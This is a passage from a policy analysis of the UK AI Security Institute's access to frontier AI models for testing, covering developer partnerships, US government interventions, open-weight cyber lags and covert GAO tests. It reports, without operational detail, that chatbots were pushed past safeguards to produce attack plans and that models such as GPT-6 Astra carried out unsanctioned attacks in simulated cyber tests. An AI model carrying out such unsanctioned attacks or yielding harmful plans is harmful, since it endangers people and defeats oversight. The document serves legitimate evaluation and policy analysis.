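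AISI has similar exchanges with other companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which AISI researchers look for weaknesses and help strengthen safeguards. AISI has also tested the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which outsiders would struggle to study.

### Is this dependence?

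AISI can't properly study how to monitor a closed model's reasoning unless the developer lets it see that reasoning, and Google DeepMind can stop sharing it at any time. AISI might also go easy on a partner. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government focused on science* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Isaac did not directly address AISI's objectivity when Fortune asked about this risk. He said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, that it concerned future questions more than current models, and that the results would be public. These are sensible precautions, but separate agreements may offer little protection if the same few people at each organisation manage both.

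The memorandum with Google DeepMind also covers a possible package of Gemini products for government departments and a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum. It rules out any advantage for the company when the government buys technology. Still, a minister who wants Gemini in schools might not welcome a damning AISI report on it.

However, neither organisation pays the other in AISI's research partnership with Google DeepMind, and both contribute people and resources. AISI also works with several competing developers, so it can learn from one about problems that another would rather not discuss. If Google DeepMind ended the agreement, AISI would keep its staff, software and tests. Losing early information and some research projects would harm its work, but it could carry on.

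Developers do put money into another AISI programme, the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to a fund of more than £27 million, or about a fifth. Microsoft also supports the project, and Computer Weekly lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as backers. The money funds about 60 projects in eight countries, not AISI's tests of models. OpenAI announced its contribution in February 2026, and in September AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation. That is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's money did not stop AISI from publishing unfavourable findings about its models, though it doesn't show how AISI would treat Google DeepMind.

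AISI looks quite independent compared with the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is putting £100 million into the lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies set the price of their own models, so the cost to them may be well below £200 million, but the lab would have trouble replacing their contribution. AISI has its own public budget and depends on developers mostly for knowledge and models.

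### The US centre

The US centre has much less money than AISI and less stable leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £60 million is about $80 million, so the comparison holds for AISI's budget before the extra £120 million. If the US centre employed 100 technical staff, its entire budget would come to $100,000 a year for each of them.

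The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, but he was pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Other staff had left too.

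The centre has agreements to test the main American developers' models, but it no longer publishes its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. As recently as July, AISI published a joint assessment with the centre of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI's willingness to publish may therefore have let the public see some American work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished.

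Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

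AISI is also close to its head of government. Computer Weekly reported that the government placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and remained AISI's chief technology officer. The more important difference is that AISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders are more likely to notice if politics starts to shape it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. A company that only wanted weak oversight would have little reason to do that, although it might prefer one federal tester to a collection of stricter state laws.

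### What smaller institutes gain and still lack

Few governments can spend £60 million a year on testing AI, but smaller institutes can avoid much of the software work by using AISI's Inspect and Engineering Playbook. They can also learn through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings government institutes together to improve testing methods. Ilott took over as its chair from the US in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. By March 2026 AISI was coordinating the network, Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

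In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Exercises like this are useful even when the models are public. If two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they can look for a mistake in their settings, grading or tools that a small institute working alone might never notice. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common good practice. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute and issued a joint statement with Germany on working together.

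Shared methods do not give a small institute the private tests or secret intelligence that AISI uses. Lloyd said that AISI works "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners on matters of national security, which suggests that other countries get less. Membership of the network also does not give an institute regular conversations with a developer's engineers. If AISI sometimes struggles to work out how best to test a model, an institute with ten staff and no agreement with the developer will struggle more.

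TechNode Global reports that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has signed an agreement with Microsoft to jointly research AI agents and develop ways of testing models. They also plan to write a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models, so Singapore is still working out the terms on which a government like its own might use them.

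## Who was given unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

Research partnerships are useful to AISI, but it also needs access to the models, preferably before public release. Until the summer of 2026, each developer decided whether to share its models. Since then, the US government has also had a say.

The table lists the main cases. Developers now often release a model in stages, and Anthropic has offered its Mythos models only to approved organisations. The table therefore counts a model as released once its developer has launched it for any group of customers.

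| Date | Model | Tester | Access before release? | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | AISI | No | Anthropic | Press report |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | AISI and the US centre | Yes | Anthropic | Joint results |
| December 2024 | o1 | AISI and the US centre | Yes | OpenAI | Joint results |
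| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Yes | Anthropic | AISI's results and a law firm's account |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | Not clear | OpenAI | AISI's results |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | AISI | Yes, but US export controls followed | Anthropic, then the US Commerce Department | Minister in Parliament |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | AISI | No | Anthropic, possibly at the White House's request | AISI director's letter; unnamed sources for the White House's part |
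| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Yes | OpenAI | AISI director's letter |
| September 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | AISI | Reportedly on hold until a US review | White House | Unnamed officials |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | AISI | Not clear | Google | Minister's statement |
| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Yes | OpenAI | Press reports of AISI's results |

### From a promise to joint tests, 2023 and 2024

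In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that a group of governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new frontier models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The agreement was only a statement of intent and did not settle which models the companies would share, how early, or with which safeguards off.

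AISI was testing some unreleased models within a few months, but it did not have access to most of them. In April 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let AISI test the models they were about to release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without giving the institute early access. Only Google DeepMind had allowed something close to early access, for its most capable Gemini models.

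Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of testing before release but thought it hard to put into practice. Politico reported that unnamed company insiders worried that other governments would demand whatever Britain got.

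When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the UK's AISI had tested the model beforehand and passed the results to the US institute, under a partnership the two governments had agreed that spring.

The US centre signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The centre also planned to work with AISI to give the companies feedback on safety. These agreements were voluntary, like AISI's arrangements.

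The two institutes then began testing models together. In September OpenAI announced that it had given both early access to a research version of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. They later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

AISI dates its account of the joint Sonnet test to 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The o1 results came out on 18 December, about two weeks after that model. The developers had a chance to act on the findings before release, but outsiders could read them only after the models were released. This evidence is still much firmer than the April press reports, because the institutes published it themselves and named the models.

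### Wider access, 2025 to May 2026

During 2025 AISI gained access to more models and to more of each model. In September it said that developers were giving it deep access to their systems. On 6 October Anthropic and OpenAI reported on their safeguards work with AISI and the US centre, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon. Anthropic also gave AISI the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that Souly and her colleagues used in their sabotage study.

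This access continued even though AISI kept finding faults. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. It gives its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back.

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* recounts that Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's abilities in order to frighten people, so governments wanted an independent check. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint that did better on AISI's cyber ranges.

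AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in May, but they don't show whether it had the model before OpenAI's customers did. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan, the AI minister, told the House of Commons on 20 May that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including over Mythos. That doesn't necessarily mean AISI had tested every model.

The US centre expanded its access at about the same time. In May it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had already signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so it now had agreements with five developers, all American.

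### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the US government certain new models before anyone else. Other "trusted partners" would see them later. RUSI explains that a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. AISI therefore could not know in advance which models it would have to wait for.

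Anthropic launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered the company by letter to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a concern that users could bypass the models' safeguards and reach hacking abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

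Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It switched off both models for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for four days.

On 16 June, the fifth day of the controls, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's record of the proceedings. The minister did not say whether AISI could still use the models.

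It is also unclear whether AISI lost all access, because the order affected testers unevenly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers kept access to the older Mythos preview. They included Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access.

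The US government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, which allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the restrictions on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

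By late July AISI was running Mythos 5 in the cyber tests that went wrong. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes that AISI used configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that customers could not buy. So the institute had regained special access to Mythos 5, if it had ever lost it, within four weeks of the controls ending. It probably lost little testing time because of them. But Anthropic had been willing to share both models, and Washington had overruled it with one letter.

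### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times soon reported that the company had not given it to AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter.

A named official then confirmed the main point, in correspondence that had begun over arranging a meeting. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. He complained that the committee had been trying to meet the institute since July, and that AISI had finally offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a reply by 15 September and didn't mention Mythos.

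ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Byrne in which De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies every day and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch, but Anthropic had done so with Claude 3 in early 2024. Mythos 5.1 does seem to be the first major model that Anthropic is known to have withheld since it began sharing them with AISI in mid-2024. This made the refusal more worrying than the earlier ones, because in 2024 the two sides were still working out how to do such testing.

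Who made the decision is less clear. Anthropic controlled the model, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* carries a Bloomberg report that the company gave AISI no explanation. But Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement as saying that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Washington was therefore at least involved in deciding who got the model next.

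On 10 September, after months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5, about three months after AISI had been able to test it. AISI lost that lead with the newer Mythos 5.1, as both were still waiting for access to it.

OpenAI took a different course that week. De Zoete told Byrne that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release began on 3 September, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson also cited the test when reporters asked about Anthropic. American officials may have already reviewed Astra, or may have been dealing with each model separately. That is likelier than the US government having already decided to keep AISI from testing any new American model before release, with OpenAI either ignoring the decision or receiving an exception for Astra.

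### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets and that the White House replied to neither. Still, the story is probably right, since sources in both governments supported it and nobody with a reason to deny it has done so.

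A senior US official told Politico the reason was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared a model with partners, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". On that account, the US government wanted to review models first and did not object to AISI testing them afterwards. But for an institute that tests models before release, a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. AISI's full testing plan takes over a month, so if the American review finished a week before the launch, AISI would have time for little more than its automated tests.

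Reporters differed in how strongly they described the request. Stan writes that the White House "asked" the companies, Bloomberg says it "told" them, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban. The companies may have seen little difference, given how the US government had treated Anthropic in June.

LBC also states that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but the reports don't establish when the White House made the request, and Anthropic had withheld the model more than three weeks before the public heard of it. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

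It is also unclear whether AISI received the three models launched on 22 September before their release. ITPro linked the request to those models but got no reply from either company. AISI told ITPro only that it continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. Opus 5.5 would have been an especially useful case, because The Next Web had suggested judging the Mythos 5.1 refusal by what Anthropic did with its next frontier model.

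The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had changed its mind and that developers could again give AISI their models before release without going against the administration's wishes, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the change to lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

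The next day, Narayan said publicly that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. His statement is the strongest evidence for the reversal, because he is a named minister describing work already under way.

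AISI's test of Google's Argon proved less than the headlines suggested. Google had announced the model on 30 September, and AISI may have received it only after that. Politico had named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the White House approached, so the test did not show that either had started sharing models again. Narayan did not list the other models. As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1, which made it difficult for Narayan to say exactly what access AISI had regained.

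Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access "after 17 days", which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption was 40 days. It could have been longer or shorter for any particular model, because the newspapers' publication dates don't show when a developer stopped or resumed sharing.

### November and December 2026

OpenAI provided the clearest sign that early access had resumed. On 1 December, AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested with their safeguards off. OpenAI had therefore given AISI access to an unreleased model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

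There is less evidence about Anthropic, whose models do not appear in the Zero Energy results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. So the next chance to see whether Anthropic gives AISI a major model before launch may not come until 2027.

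Burnham raised the subject with the developers himself. According to 10 Downing Street, he spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on 28 November and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. He pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were finding in their own research. He also offered other countries AISI's expertise, which would presumably be more useful to them if AISI could count on getting models early.

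On 30 November Downing Street published a letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026). According to Inc. Russia, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn about new abilities late, even if developers kept every promise about pre-deployment access. If a company uses a model only for its own research, testers have no release date to plan around.

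The letter also describes how much AI research the companies' own models now do. OpenAI's researchers each direct agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI drew on information from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups for the letter, and much of the data came from the developers' internal assessments. Developers were therefore willing to tell AISI a good deal about how they used AI internally, but receiving a company's own measurements is different from being able to test its models.

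### Access now needs two governments' goodwill

AISI's access to unreleased models has grown a great deal since April 2024, when Google DeepMind was the only leading developer giving it anything like early access. Anthropic and OpenAI have since supplied unreleased models too, sometimes with safeguards off, and AISI has tested new snapshots as well as finished products. AISI kept its access through a change of government in each country, its own move to a new department and repeated unflattering findings.

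The access was never secure, however. A developer could legally withhold a model, and Anthropic apparently did so without telling AISI why. In June the US government took that choice away from Anthropic for 18 days. In September the government reportedly made a request instead, and Anthropic appears to have complied.

If one developer refuses to share its models, AISI can still test other developers' models. But the US government can stop several developers from sharing at once, because nearly all the companies whose models AISI most wants to test are American. AISI's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in place when the White House reportedly intervened in September. According to the Telegraph, a British minister had to lobby before AISI could use the arrangements again.

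## What can be tested without the developer's consent

When a developer refuses early access, AISI can still download and run an open-weight model, or use a closed model as a paying customer. It has complete control over open-weight models, but they are some way behind the best models. A customer account gives it access to newer models, but only with any filters the developer has added.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

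In July 2026, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which had looked like the strongest open-weight models at hacking when they came out. They performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests.

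To calculate the lag, AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then looked for closed models with a similar success rate and counted the months between the releases:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model that matches it

AISI made the same comparison on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company, using the average number of steps each model completed in ten attempts.

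| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None given; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row doesn't fit AISI's headline. Sonnet 4.5 came out 7 months before V4-Pro and was not among the best hacking models at the time, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must be longer than 7 months. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence.

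Both models did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI could not tell whether they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than closed models. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but his explanation fits the results.

A shorter lag also doesn't have to mean a smaller gap in ability, because closed models have been improving faster. If the best models' cyber time horizon doubles every *d* months, then a lag of *L* months puts the closed models ahead by a factor of:

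2^(*L*/*d*)

With AISI's November 2025 doubling time of 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months gives 1.8 to 2.8 times. Both doubling times are estimates, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the lag has shortened while the gap in ability has not narrowed. The gap may now be wider still, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends in April. AISI would not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

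AISI warned against applying the lag to anything other than hacking. A lag is measured on one set of tests, and a model can be closer to the frontier in one subject than in another. The US centre, CAISI, found such a difference in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was 4 months older. Across all of CAISI's tests, it only matched GPT-5.2, which was 6 months older. Neither figure measures how far behind open-weight models are in biology.

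Measuring the lag also depends on access to closed models. AISI could say that GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind only because it had results for Opus 4.6 to compare it with. If developers stopped cooperating, AISI could still score every new open-weight model, but it would have no reliable recent results for closed models.

The tests are cheap. At developers' advertised prices, an attempt at The Last Ones using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Attackers can get the same prices. AISI's costs may have differed, because it did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services. It also made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably slightly underestimated those models' capabilities.

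### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would need the GPU memory of eight Isambard-AI nodes. But Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until later that month, so at first testers had to use a hosted version, as they would with a closed model.

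On 23 July, AISI and the US centre published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One of these was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

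On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, so by AISI's method Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this range. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed every step in one of ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the one success shows that the model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access.

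Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out. By late November, AISI had not listed a fuller test among its publications.

An institute that can test a model without the developer's consent may still need its own government's approval to publish the results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the US centre tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came out a week after its launch.

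The bigger problem with open-weight models is that AISI can test one without the developer's consent only after anyone can download it. By then the developer can't recall the model or add safeguards to the downloaded copies, so AISI's results can help people defend themselves but can't change the release. To test the weights earlier, AISI has to ask the developer, as it would with a closed model.

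### The US auditors who tested four chatbots in secret

A tester can also sign up for a closed product without saying why. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO published the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

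The GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. Investigators tested each platform once. They then checked what they safely could by consulting experts, doing research and visiting sites.

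All four platforms refused some requests or otherwise triggered safeguards, but all four gave the investigators usable information in less than 12 hours. The GAO called the resulting plans "largely viable", although they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps. The information was not new, but according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the GAO was concerned that the platforms took hours to assemble plans that could otherwise have taken weeks or months.

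The GAO did not measure that saving in time. Anthropic reasonably objected that the tests had no baseline, so they could not show how much more a user got from a chatbot than from internet searches. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). AISI makes this kind of comparison in its human uplift studies and could run one on a public product without anyone's permission.

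OpenAI questioned how much of the plans had come from ChatGPT. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI accepted that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies. It replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, and said Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay described in the GAO's report. Counting bad responses can also miss the danger of a plan assembled from many answers that look harmless separately.

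The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests for statistical analysis and that the results did not support comparisons between platforms. It also hid which platform had produced which plan, and withheld its prompts to prevent copying. This secrecy was sensible, but it makes the findings hard to check. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for more detail so it could reproduce them and improve its safeguards.

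Even with these limits, the GAO showed that a determined customer could get past the safeguards on all four products, and it needed neither a supercomputer nor a developer's help. AISI could test more thoroughly because its software can repeat a test hundreds of times on any model with a public API.

### What a customer account can't show

Customers have to accept a company's terms of service, which limit how they may use its product. Google's policy, for example, prohibits using its models to generate content that enables dangerous activities. A tester who asks for help making a bomb appears to break that rule whatever their motive, and the company can close their account.

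One company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. If it had done so on the first day, the GAO might have had to start again under another name. Two other companies' platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. A tester therefore has to keep its own copy of everything, which Inspect does automatically.

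Developers may also treat customers differently. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told the GAO that it moderates accounts differently and considers paid American ones less risky than free or foreign ones. The GAO used paid American accounts, so an investigator in London might have met stricter filters and reached a more reassuring conclusion about the same model.

Closed products also change, sometimes without notice. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and models from the GPT-5 series. By the time it published its results about seven months later, all four companies said they had improved their products. That may well be true, but an outsider who repeated the tests and got more refusals would not know whether the company had changed the model, the filters or only how it treated that account.

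The most serious limitation is that filters hide what a model can do. Suppose a filter blocks some tasks regardless of how hard they are. The share of tasks that the tester sees the model complete is then:

observed success = underlying ability × share of tasks the filter lets through

Suppose one model can do 80% of a set of hacking tasks and has a filter that lets 30% of them through. A second model can do 30% of the tasks, and its filter lets 80% through. Both score 24%. The tester could count the refusals and guess that the first model is better at hacking, but it would still not know how the model would have done on the blocked tasks.

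An ability hidden by a model's filters still matters because some people will use the model without those filters, whether by bypassing them, stealing the weights or getting special permission from the developer.

### Models that neither route reaches

Developers release some of their strongest models only to approved users, so other testers cannot download the weights or open an account. Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview to critical industry partners, according to *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, a Developments Today report based on an Ars Technica article. AISI could test the model because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launching it.

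Other models are on public sale with their most dangerous abilities blocked. AISI can buy access to one of these and test whether the blocks hold, but it can't measure the abilities behind them. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions keep them on. Had they used the public versions, the filters might have stopped the American models early while Kimi K3 carried on. Readers might then have concluded that the Chinese model was better at hacking, even though it was well behind.

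AISI could try to estimate a restricted model's abilities from similar models that are easier to get. Developments Today reports that abilities comparable to Mythos Preview's may already be emerging in other leading models. But AISI learned how close Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were in ability by testing both, and extrapolating from older models would have underestimated them.

AISI could also wait for an open-weight model to match the closed one. In hacking, that might take 4 to 7 months if the recent pace continued, but waiting would defeat the purpose of the test. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders can use that time well only if someone tests the closed model at the start.

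The table sets out what AISI can do on its own with each type of model.

| Type of model | What AISI can test alone | How old or incomplete the picture is |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, already released | Abilities, safeguards, internals and the effects of retraining | Complete for that model, but 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking as of July 2026; the lag in other subjects may differ |
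| Open-weight, launched but not yet downloadable | Whatever the hosted version allows | Partial, as with the first tests of Kimi K3 |
| Closed, on general sale | Safeguards, ordinary behaviour and the abilities that filters let through | Current on the day of the test, but a minimum for ability, and the product may change |
| Closed, on sale with dangerous abilities blocked | Whether the blocks hold | Little or nothing about the blocked abilities unless the blocks fail |
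| Closed, for approved users only | Nothing unless the developer approves AISI | Only older or rival models and other people's reports |
| Unreleased, or used only inside the company | Nothing | Only what the developer chooses to disclose |

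## Did capability change the bargaining position?

AISI can test models much better than it could in 2023, and developers now share far more with it. It is unclear whether the first caused the second. During the same years, models became more dangerous, the US government took up testing, and politicians began to worry. Any of these changes could have made developers more willing to share.

### Why a developer might say yes

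A simple model helps to separate these explanations. It is a simplification made for this comparison, not a theory taken from AISI or the developers. A developer grants access when:

*B* + *R* > *C*

Here *B* is the benefit of being tested, *R* is the expected cost of refusing, and *C* is the cost of being tested.

Outside testing helps a developer find faults it can fix before release, and provides an opinion that governments may trust more than the company's own. RUSI argues that early access for the US government can also give a company an advantage when that government buys technology, so a company may want to offer access even if no rule requires it.

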